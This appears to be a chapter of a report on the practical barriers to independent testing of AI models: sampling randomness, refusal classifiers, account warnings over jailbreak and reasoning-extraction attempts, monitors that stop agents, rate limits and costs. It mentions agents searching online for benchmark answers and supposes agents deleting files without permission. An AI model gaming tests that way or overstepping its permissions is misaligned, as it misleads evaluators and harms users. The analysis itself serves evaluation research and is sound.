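Suppose a test has 500 questions. A model always gets 300 right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its average score is 70%, but the score of a single run has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two runs of the same model will differ by more than two points about one time in six. If a paper reports a two-point improvement from one run of each model, the difference may be due to chance.

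Researchers can deal with this by running the test several times and reporting the spread, which is good practice at any temperature. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation. One advantage of a fixed default temperature is that the results describe the model as customers use it, which a score at temperature 0 may not do.

Repeated runs can't help if the developer changes the default temperature, because the researcher would see the answers shift and could easily think the model had changed.

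Google suggests that users who want consistent output write explicit rules into the prompt. Its guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash said this was "to ensure determinism", while its current migration guide says "to maximize determinism". The current wording is more accurate because rules can narrow the range of sensible answers, but the server still chooses tokens at random.

### Studies of output variety

A fixed temperature is a bigger problem when a researcher wants to measure variety, for example whether a model's stories all sound alike or whether it gives the same political opinion every time.

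Without log-probabilities, a researcher repeating Santurkar and colleagues' opinion survey would have to ask each question many times and count the answers. The counts would depend on both the model and the temperature. In the list example, a model that gives B 60% at T = 1 would produce it 79% of the time at T = 0.5. A researcher who doesn't know the server's temperature couldn't tell whether a 79% result came from this model at T = 0.5 or from a more confident model at T = 1.

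A researcher who knew the temperature could correct for this by raising each observed share to the power T and rescaling so that the shares add up to one. Doing this to the T = 0.5 column recovers the original 60% and 30%. The correction can't recover an option that top-p has removed, because that option's observed share is zero. It also doesn't apply to a reasoning model's final answer, because temperature affects every token of the trace and the combined effect on the answer is hard to predict.

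The loss of control over sampling settings most affects comparisons between companies' models. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports that models faced with probabilistic choices tend to put almost all the probability on one option. A low temperature would exaggerate that pattern. If one company's model gives more varied answers than another's, its training may have preserved more variety, or the company may use a higher temperature.

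Researchers can still ask a model for more varied answers or rephrase the question. Both may change the answers, but they also change the prompt. With a temperature setting, a researcher could keep the prompt the same, raise the temperature, and measure how quickly quality fell as the answers became more varied.

### Temperature zero and identical outputs

Developers can fairly reply that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. When two tokens have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and all the text after it may then differ.

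A model's reply to the same prompt can vary with how many other people are using the server. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is usually the main cause of the variation. Many engineers had blamed the way graphics processors do many calculations at once and may finish them in any order.

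Horace He asked an open-weight Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". He then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

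The hundred identical tokens that the experiment produced at temperature 0 are far more than a test with one-letter answers needs. On such a test, an answer will change only when two options are almost tied. Losing temperature 0 therefore matters for short answers without reasoning, even though it never made outputs perfectly repeatable.

Small differences have more time to grow in long reasoning traces. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 and changed only the hardware and batch size. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its replies by up to 9,000 tokens. Temperature 0 would therefore help replication much less on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, and researchers would still need repeated runs.

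Fully repeatable output is possible, but slower. In one of He's tests, an improved version of the repeatable method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Researchers running an open-weight model can choose to accept that delay, but on a closed API only the developer can switch to the repeatable method.

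## Warnings, refusals and blocked accounts

Fixed settings and missing log-probabilities affect every customer in the same way. Enforcement is less predictable, because whether a request succeeds can depend on its wording and on what the account has sent before. Researchers can lose part of a test to refusals, or lose the account they use for all their tests.

### The o1 warnings

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, people immediately tried to make it reveal its hidden reasoning trace, and OpenAI emailed some of them warnings. Other outlets soon repeated Ars Technica's report on the emails. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that OpenAI accused recipients of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" in ChatGPT and said further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens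 people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* explains that "GPT-4o with Reasoning" was OpenAI's internal name for o1.

One recipient, Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, complained about the email on Twitter. He had been trying to jailbreak the model, or get past its safeguards with specially written prompts. OpenAI's description of such behaviour was accurate, but red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws, also use jailbreaks, and the warning did not distinguish them from other users.

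Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what triggered the emails. Some users blamed the phrase "reasoning trace", and others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) provides the most specific evidence, a screenshot from a prompt engineer at Scale AI who received a warning in the chat after telling o1-mini not to "tell me anything about your reasoning trace". The system seems to have reacted to the phrase and ignored the "not", although a single screenshot can't rule out an earlier prompt as the cause.

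OpenAI did not immediately reply to Business Insider's request for comment. The three outlets describe threats, but none confirms that OpenAI banned anyone.

### Azure's notices in 2025

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. In September 2025, Powell, an Azure customer, posted a notice saying that Microsoft was limiting requests from Powell's company and giving it 24 hours to fix a violation (*Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, 2025). Powell wrote that the company hadn't recently changed its prompts and asked which one had broken the rules.

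The notice didn't identify the prompt. It listed two possible error messages, one for "chain-of-thought distillation" and one for biosecurity. It also warned that circumventing the safeguards against "output of raw CoT" could lead to suspension. If the customer didn't fix the problem, Microsoft could suspend the models under one Azure resource or under the customer's whole subscription.

Twelve days after Powell's post, a moderator replied that Microsoft would restore the resource the next day. The moderator also advised removing phrases such as "think step by step" and "explain your reasoning" from the prompts. Researchers have used "think step by step" for years because it improves older models' answers, so a test written for those models could trigger the same warning on a newer one.

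Another customer, Messatsu92, described in *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP* an internal assistant that displayed its reasoning steps to staff in regulated work. The customer turned the display off after receiving a similar message from Microsoft. Someone who replied to the post explained that customers may show their users the official reasoning summaries. According to this person, Microsoft treats "explain your reasoning" as suspicious because a customer who already gets summaries has no need to ask.

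Researchers have a reason to ask a model to justify its answer. In the planted-hint test, they may want to know whether it mentions the professor's opinion when a user makes the same request, and they can't learn that from a summary written by another model.

Azure customers reported other blocks that month, not all of them related to reasoning. Nell (2025), in *OpenAI Access Blocked*, lost access while "testing various prompts" and got it back within 19 days. Microsoft replied but did not say what had caused the block. Vidibor (2025), in *AzureOpenAI Error*, was blocked during a load test.

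Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* says that the company emails customers once it has confirmed abuse and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends them. In Powell's case the limits were already in place when the notice arrived, and Nell learned of the block from an error message. A mistaken block can ruin a study that has to collect all its answers in the same week, even if Microsoft later lifts it.

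### Refused requests for reasoning

Anthropic now screens individual requests to several recent Claude models with classifiers, separate programs that check each request and can stop it before or during the reply. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the "reasoning_extraction" category covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer. Typical triggers are a scratchpad section that the model fills in before answering or a reasoning field in structured output. Customers can still ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result.

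For the question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100, researchers should therefore be able to ask "Which option is right, and why?", but a prompt that asks Claude to write out all its private working before it chooses could be refused. Before reasoning models existed, scratchpads were a common way to get a model's working, and many older tests include one. The refusals can make those tests unusable on new Claude models unless researchers change the prompt, which prevents an exact comparison with the old results.

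Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* refers to internal reasoning when describing the category, while its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the category covers attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. Anthropic gives that summary to any customer who requests it through the proper setting, so a customer may be refused for asking the model for something the API would have provided.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls its blocking safeguards "intentionally broad". The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A researcher who asks Claude to classify old test prompts could therefore get a refusal because of a sentence in one of them.

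Anthropic charges for reasoning-extraction refusals even when the customer receives no text. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in categories where it measures few false positives. It doesn't publish its false-positive rates. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output, and it admits that harmless security work can trigger them.

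For some categories of refusal, customers can have the refused request passed to another Claude model. This feature is off by default on the API and unavailable for reasoning extraction. Each reply includes the name of the model that answered. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send later turns of the same conversation directly to the substitute without marking a new handoff, so a researcher who uses this feature has to check the model name on every reply.

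When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not always tell users when their requests were switched to another model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that some requests about advanced AI development went to a less capable model without notice to the user, although Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document. After AI researchers protested, the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the switches visible that week.

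Until then, anyone who tested how well Fable 5 could do AI research risked recording a weaker model's answers under Fable 5's name. The API now labels these refusals "frontier_llm", so researchers can count them, but they still can't find out how Fable 5 would have done on those tasks.

### What refusals do to a score

Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 prompts to measure how often it gives harmful answers. Of these, 800 are ordinary and 200 concern sensitive subjects. Without a classifier, the model would give harmful answers to 2% of the ordinary prompts and 30% of the sensitive ones. The classifier refuses 150 of the sensitive prompts. With these invented figures, the results are:

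| Prompts | Sent | Harmful without a classifier | Refused | Harmful among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 16 | 0 | 16 of 800 |
| Sensitive | 200 | 60 | 150 | 15 of 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | 150 | 31 of 850 (3.6%) |

If the researcher drops the refused prompts, the model's rate of harmful answers appears to be 3.6%, less than half the true rate of 7.6%. This happens because sensitive prompts made up a fifth of the original sample but only about 6% of the prompts that got answers. An identical model without a classifier would score 7.6% and appear about twice as dangerous.

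Counting every refusal as a safe answer gives a harmful-answer rate of 31 in 1,000, or 3.1%. That is a fair measure of what customers would receive from the model and classifier together, but a poor measure of the model itself. Without further assumptions, the model's own rate could be anywhere from 3.1%, if none of the 150 refused prompts would have led to a harmful answer, to 18.1%, if all of them would have.

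The researcher could narrow this range by applying the 30% rate from the 50 answered sensitive prompts to all 200. In this example, the correction gives the true rate of 7.6%, because the refused prompts were no more dangerous than the answered ones. But a real classifier is designed to catch the most dangerous prompts. If half of the refused prompts would have produced harmful answers, the true rate would be 10.6%, but the correction would still give 7.6%.

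Refusals can bias tests of ability too. Anthropic says that harmless machine learning and biology work can trigger its classifiers. If the classifiers block mostly the advanced questions in a science test and the researcher leaves those questions out, the remaining questions are easier and the model's score goes up. If the researcher marks them as wrong instead, the score falls below the model's real ability.

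A good report would therefore give the number of refusals in each category and the score under each way of counting them. Anthropic's labels make this easier than it was in 2024, when Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a filter had blocked a request or the model had declined it.

### Monitoring that stops an agent

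With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that can stop an agent partway through a task. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. It looks at consequential steps, such as deleting data or sending sensitive information. If it detects a possible problem, it can block further requests in that conversation, which the customer has no general way to resume.

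This protects ordinary customers, who don't want an agent to delete their files. But it can also remove the rollouts that a researcher studying misbehaving agents needs. A refusal usually depends on what the researcher sent, while a stop depends on what the agent did or was thinking of doing.

Suppose an agent would destroy files without permission in 20 of 200 rollouts. The monitor stops 15 of those rollouts before the damage, and also stops five harmless ones. The researcher sees five cases of destruction among the 180 completed rollouts, a rate of 2.8%, when the true rate is 10%. Counting every stopped rollout as misbehaviour would give 12.5%.

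The researcher can narrow this range by checking what the agent did before each stop. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so the agent may have already completed a harmful action by the time it is stopped. But if something in the hidden reasoning triggered the stop, the researcher's records may show only normal actions. OpenAI's alert gives at most a category of concern, and sometimes gives no reason.

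OpenAI warns that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed its instructions. Researchers therefore can't measure misbehaviour by counting stops. If OpenAI improves the monitor between two studies, the same model could appear safer or more dangerous in the second.

### Results that depend on the account

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. Two researchers could therefore send the same prompts to the same model and get different refusal rates because of their accounts' histories.

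A researcher's own tests can change that history. OpenAI says that if an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, the company may temporarily apply extra checks to every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. A group that tests dangerous biology questions on Monday and ordinary chemistry on Tuesday may therefore get different results than if it had run the tests in the opposite order.

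A whole organisation can also lose access after repeated violations, so a student who tests a model's biology safeguards could put an entire department's research at risk. An organisation can give OpenAI a safety identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can trace a violation to one person. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that after a clear violation, OpenAI blocks that person's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests and currently can't unblock it. These blocks mainly concern suspicious requests about biology and chemistry.

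### Do the rules deter research?

The companies' general terms allow little uninvited safety testing. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access or face other penalties, but a red-teamer usually has to try to circumvent a safeguard to find out whether it works.

Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading developers' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. They reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Their source for this is an article by Marcus and Reid Southen, who also co-wrote the Longpre paper.

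The paper also describes subtler effects. Researchers wait for someone else to try a method first, or choose less sensitive subjects. Some share their findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce. The risk of losing an account is a strong deterrent because a researcher may need the same account for several unrelated projects.

This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It shows that experienced researchers worried about enforcement, but not how many studies they abandoned. The terms haven't stopped outside testing altogether, since Longpre and colleagues cite more than a dozen published studies that found ways past models' safeguards. But those studies can't show what other researchers decided not to attempt, and people at well-known universities may have found it easier to take the risk.

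### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. It has a precedent in computer security, where the US Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers.

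A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from moderation and suspension. A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts qualify, or it could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Involving outside bodies matters because, according to the paper, companies' own access programmes tend to favour people with connections to their staff.

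For most academics, the technical commitment would probably make more difference. In its emails about o1, OpenAI threatened to cut off access, and a promise not to sue wouldn't have addressed that. But the technical proposal was designed for suspended accounts, so it fits the newest measures imperfectly. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, can refuse a request and leave the account in good standing. A safe harbour for current research would also need to cover individual refusals and stopped agents.

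Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting researchers such exemptions. A request for dangerous instructions looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or an attacker, and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Anthropic warns that misuse of Fable 5 could contribute to large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would help if universities vetted researchers, but developers would have to trust those checks, and a mistake could do more harm with today's models than with those of 2024.

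This argument is weaker for research on reasoning, where developers mainly worry about distillation. A university group that collects a few thousand scratchpads about harmless questions gives a rival little to train on, especially if it doesn't publish them all. A developer could approve a limited study like this without allowing bulk copying of the model.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposals. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* directs anyone who finds a safety or security problem to its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. But a reporting channel doesn't by itself protect the account a researcher used to find the problem. The year after the proposals, Klyman and co-authors' review still found no developer that offered full protection.

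Anthropic lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which covers its Opus models. It also plans to consider wider access to Fable for defensive security and biology research. It doesn't seem to offer anything similar to people who study reasoning. It advises them to reword the prompt and, if Claude still refuses, to send the request's ID to customer support.

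## Rate limits and the cost of testing at scale

Developers limit how much text even an account in good standing can send per minute, and some also cap how much it can spend per month. These limits rise as an account builds a payment history, so they mostly affect newcomers. Cost is a longer-lasting problem, particularly for tests of agents, where one run of a benchmark can cost thousands of dollars.

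### Requests, tokens and tiers

APIs set several limits at once, usually on requests and tokens per minute, and reject further requests when an account reaches any of them. In an example from OpenAI, an account may send 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty very short requests would reach the request limit with almost all of the tokens unused. Rejected requests also count towards the limit, so a program that keeps resending them can keep the account blocked.

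Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that allowances refill continuously. A limit of 60 requests a minute may therefore work as one request per second, and a program that sends all 60 at once may get errors.

The allowance depends on the account's tier. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI cut its paid tiers from five to three, called Build, Launch and Grow. Accounts move up automatically as users buy more credit. Respan, a software vendor, gives the thresholds as $5, $100 and $500 in total purchases. A year earlier, according to Willison (2025), the top tier required $1,000.

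New customers also start with higher limits than they used to. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* listed 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute for the lowest tier, while *GPT-6 Astra* now lists 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5, as much as its highest standard tier allowed in September 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, has limits a quarter as high as Opus 5.5's.

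Both companies say the limits prevent abuse and share capacity fairly. Anthropic also wants to stop customers from overspending by accident. It starts some new organisations in an Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than its standard tiers, and describes this as a protection against fraud.

### How long 300,000 prompts would take

A study of 300,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies. If each reply uses 2,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, the study needs 600 million output tokens. The table shows how long the study would take a new customer under different limits. The Claude figures are for Anthropic's lowest standard tier, and the token limit for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from OpenAI's *Compare models*.

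| Limit | Time for 300,000 replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2: 4,000 requests a minute | 75 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2: 100,000 output tokens a minute | 4 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2: $500 of spending a month | 4 years |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 million tokens a minute, with replies capped at 4,000 | 20 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 million tokens a minute, with replies capped at 25,000 | 5 days |

Anthropic's spending cap is by far the tightest limit. The study's output alone costs $24,000 at Fable 5.2's standard price. A new account running at full speed would reach its $500 monthly cap in about two hours and then have to wait until the next month.

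A group can ask Anthropic for a higher cap, and the highest standard tier allows up to $200,000 a month in spending. But Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* says customers can request higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones. A new group may therefore have to start its study before it can request enough capacity to finish it.

The two results for GPT-6.2 Astra differ because OpenAI counts the maximum reply length the researcher sets toward the rate limit, even if the reply is much shorter. With the 25,000 tokens OpenAI recommends for a first trial, a new account can send only 40 requests a minute. A cap of 4,000 tokens allows about six times as many, but it cuts off the replies with the longest reasoning, which are often to the hardest questions. Anthropic counts only the tokens Claude generates, so its customers don't face this trade-off.

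OpenAI's token limits wouldn't delay a funded group for long. According to Respan, an account reaches the top tier with its first $500 of credit, and that tier allows 40 million tokens a minute on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even with 25,000 tokens reserved for each reply, the study could finish within about three hours. OpenAI also sets a separate monthly usage limit for each organisation, which could still stop the study.

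Google limits how fast some customers can spend. In September 2026, Google's *Rate limits* listed a maximum of $10 in any ten minutes for the first paid tier, depending on the account's history, and a billing cap of $250. An account spending at the maximum rate would reach that cap in just over four hours. The highest tier requires $1,000 of past payments and at least 30 days since the first payment, so a new group can't get it immediately by paying more.

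Researchers who don't need immediate answers can submit prompts as a batch, which the developer processes when it has spare capacity. Batches have their own limits. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 200,000 queued requests, so a study with 300,000 prompts needs a second round. OpenAI's lowest tier allows 3 million queued input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, which is 15,000 prompts of 200 tokens each. The researcher would have to refill that queue 19 times to run the same study, but the next tier's queue holds all 300,000 prompts.

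### Sudden traffic and automatic blocks

A researcher can stay within every per-minute limit and still get errors if their traffic rises too quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI changed its error codes so that programs could tell this problem from an overloaded server. The company recommends that customers who reach 1 million input tokens a minute increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, it takes about an hour and a half to get from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute.

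Anthropic limits how far an account's usage can rise above its recent peak from one minute to the next, although batches are exempt. Alibaba Cloud also rejects sudden surges. These rules usually only delay a researcher's tests, as long as the test software retries rejected requests. If it records them as wrong answers instead, the model's score will be too low.

Automatic abuse blocks can last much longer. In *Azure AI Foundry*, Le (2026) described running a small batch of requests on Microsoft's cloud service, which then reported suspicious activity. Le deleted the affected models but couldn't set up any others for several days, and so couldn't use $1,000 of free start-up credits. A Microsoft moderator said the block was a deliberate safety measure and that Le would have to appeal. The moderator listed repeated requests and high-frequency calls among the possible triggers.

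Microsoft didn't say which trigger applied to Le, so something other than volume may have caused the block. But a benchmark consists of repeated, frequent requests, and the system evidently sometimes flags tests as attacks. Vidibor's block during a load test also suggests that volume was the cause.

### What agent tests cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) gives an unusually full public account of what a broad agent test costs. It covers nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Each model ran through a scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its steps. Running the tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the work from weeks to hours.

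The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs. In the logs, they also found agents searching online for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the tasks. One scaffold leaked data, so the team had to throw out results it had already paid for.

That $40,000 paid for only one run of each combination, which gives little information about reliability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark where performance can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every run of every task, the second figure would be about 2%. The agent must therefore be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a single run can't show which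 tasks it does reliably. Running everything in HAL eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face puts the cost at about $9,500 per evaluation, including about $8,000 in API fees for the agent and $1,320 for grading by another model. A version that checks only the code, without running it, costs about $4,200.

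These figures are based on older models. HAL tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at September 2025 prices, and the PaperBench estimate is for OpenAI's o1. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic's current top model costs $8 and $40 respectively, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

More recent bills come from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records what it costs to run different models with the same agent software. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected these figures in June 2026 for one pass through each of five benchmarks:

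| | Commit0 | GAIA | SWT-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multimodal | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 54 | 165 | 500 | 500 | 517 | 1,736 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $810 | $935 | $641 | $2,747 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $460 | $760 | $1,453 | $3,095 |
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $735 | $715 | $2,270 | $5,699 |

Running all five benchmarks eight times on all three models would cost about $92,000. The price per task seems to have fallen. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, cost between $1.43 and $1.87 per task here, compared with a median of $3.26 in HAL's data. The comparison is rough because HAL used different scaffolds and only 50 of the 500 tasks.

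The price per token is a poor guide to the final bill. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking company, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so most of the difference probably came from how many tokens they used. To estimate a budget, researchers need a small trial run with each model.

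### Why agent benchmarks are harder to shrink

Benchmarks made of fixed questions contain a lot of redundancy. Hugging Face describes how researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Another team used 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU to estimate scores on the full benchmark, with an error of about 2%.

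Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, helps researchers choose which questions to keep. If p is the probability that a model solves a task, then under a standard model the information that one attempt gives about its ability is

I = p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, so a task a model solves 95% of the time is about a fifth as informative as one it solves half the time.

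*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applied this idea to agents by keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, shrinking the benchmarks by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, which Hugging Face rounds to 2 to 3.5.

Agent benchmarks usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks, while a question benchmark may have thousands, so there are fewer tasks to remove. Success on one task is also a weak predictor of success on another. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across benchmarks. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a small set of tasks chosen with one scaffold may give misleading results with another. Each remaining task still needs a full rollout, often with dozens of calls to the model.

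The smaller benchmarks preserve rankings much better than scores. In Ndzomga's tests, rankings from the best selections of tasks had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with rankings from the full benchmarks. But those selections could predict 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest setting and only 54% in the hardest. They are good enough for deciding which of two agents is better, but much less useful to a safety researcher who needs to know whether an agent deletes files without permission in 1% or 10% of rollouts. The method also requires results from earlier agents, which don't exist for a new test.

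Shi and colleagues instead tried to shorten each rollout. Their program, EarlyEval, is trained on past rollouts from the same benchmark and stops a new one when it can confidently predict success or failure. In one example, an agent made the right one-line fix at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. Across three benchmarks, EarlyEval skipped 13 to 26% of steps and predicted 89 to 97% of outcomes correctly. On average, it changed agents' measured success rates by only one or two percentage points.

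Early stopping is riskier in safety tests, because an agent may do something harmful after its success is clear. Even if the best savings from both methods multiplied fully, an agent benchmark would still cost about a sixth of what it does now.

### Two budgets at current prices

For the 300,000 short answers, the choice of model affects the cost most. The table uses OpenAI's announced price for GPT-6 Luna, the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* for its larger models, and Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2. The costs are based on an assumed 2,000 output tokens per answer and exclude input, which would add about 2% for prompts of 200 tokens.

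| Model | Price per million output tokens | 300,000 answers | With half-price delayed processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $300 | $150 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $24,000 | $12,000 |

A student could pay for the study on GPT-6 Luna, and a small grant would cover GPT-6.1 Sol. But harder questions could easily raise the cost. If the models needed an average of 20,000 tokens per answer, the bill would be ten times higher, or $60,000 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the standard price, and most of that would pay for reasoning the researcher never sees.

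Agents cost more because the model has to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. Caching reduces this cost by saving the results of processing text, so that sending the same text again costs less. With GPT-6.2 Astra, storing text in the cache for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and reading it again costs $0.40 per million.

Consider an agent that takes 40 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 more, half of them written by the model. One rollout on GPT-6.2 Astra would then cost:

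| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text stored in the cache | 88,000 | $0.88 |
| Text read from the cache | 1,872,000 | $0.75 |
| Output, including hidden reasoning | 40,000 | $1.60 |
| Total | | $3.23 |

The experiment that changed one sentence at step 3 of a 40-step conversation needed about 2,000 full rollouts for each of the sentence's two versions. At $3.23 each, testing that one sentence on one model cost about $12,900. Without caching, the 4,000 rollouts would cost about $69,000. Fable 5.2 has the same prices for ordinary input and output, so the experiment would cost a similar amount on that model. A $500 monthly cap would cover only about 150 of the rollouts.

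The cost of an agent task grows faster than its number of steps, because the agent reprocesses the growing conversation at each step. With 120 steps instead of 40, one rollout costs about $13.40 and the whole experiment about $53,500. Cost prevents few studies of short answers, except on the most expensive models, but it can easily prevent a carefully repeated agent study.

### Falling prices, discounts and shared results

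Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold each year. Even at the slowest rate, a $24,000 study would cost about $2,700 a year later on a newer model with the same ability. But the lower price comes too late for researchers who want to know what the newest models can do before many people start using them. Cottier estimated that testing new capabilities thoroughly may cost millions of dollars a year.

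Reasoning has raised the cost of testing. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis spent $109 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1. o1 produced eight times as many tokens, and each token cost more. Lower token prices have since offset some of this increase, but models now take on much longer tasks.

Delayed processing halves the price of a batch on many models. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also offered 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. These discounts suit the 300,000 short answers because no answer depends on another.

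They work poorly for agents because an agent can't start its next step until the last one finishes. With waits of up to two hours per step, 40 steps could take more than three days. The agent would also need a cache that lasts longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI's 12-hour cache costs twice as much to write, which would reduce the saving in the 40-step example from 30% to about 11%, assuming the discount also covers cached text.

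Since October 2026, eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 a month in free API credits. At the full amount, a year of credits would pay for the $6,000 study on GPT-6.1 Sol. The model would be out of date by then, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol. The credits are a subscriber benefit rather than a research grant, so neither eligibility nor the amount depends on the merit of a proposed study.

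Dollar prices also burden some researchers more than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) notes that exchange rate changes can raise costs for people who earn in another currency. It also cites research showing that speakers of less widely used languages pay more for the same amount of useful output. A group in Africa that tests a model in a local language may therefore pay more than an American group for an equivalent study, and have a smaller budget to pay from.

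Sharing results could stop several groups from paying for the same test. *Messier* (2026) gathers results from many agent benchmarks in one place and adds new runs that cost about $10,000. HAL also publishes its logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Researchers can search these logs at almost no cost for behaviour the original team wasn't looking for.

Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. That seems optimistic for agent benchmarks, since reuse would halve the bill, and Ndzomga's method saves about that much at the low end of its range. Old logs also can't show how an agent would respond to a different prompt or how a newly released model would perform, so researchers have to pay for new runs to test either.

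### Computing costs and developers' choices

Part of the cost of testing agents would remain under any policy, because agents need a lot of computing. Hidden reasoning takes as much computing as visible reasoning, so developers can reasonably charge for it, but they chose to hide it from the people who pay for it.

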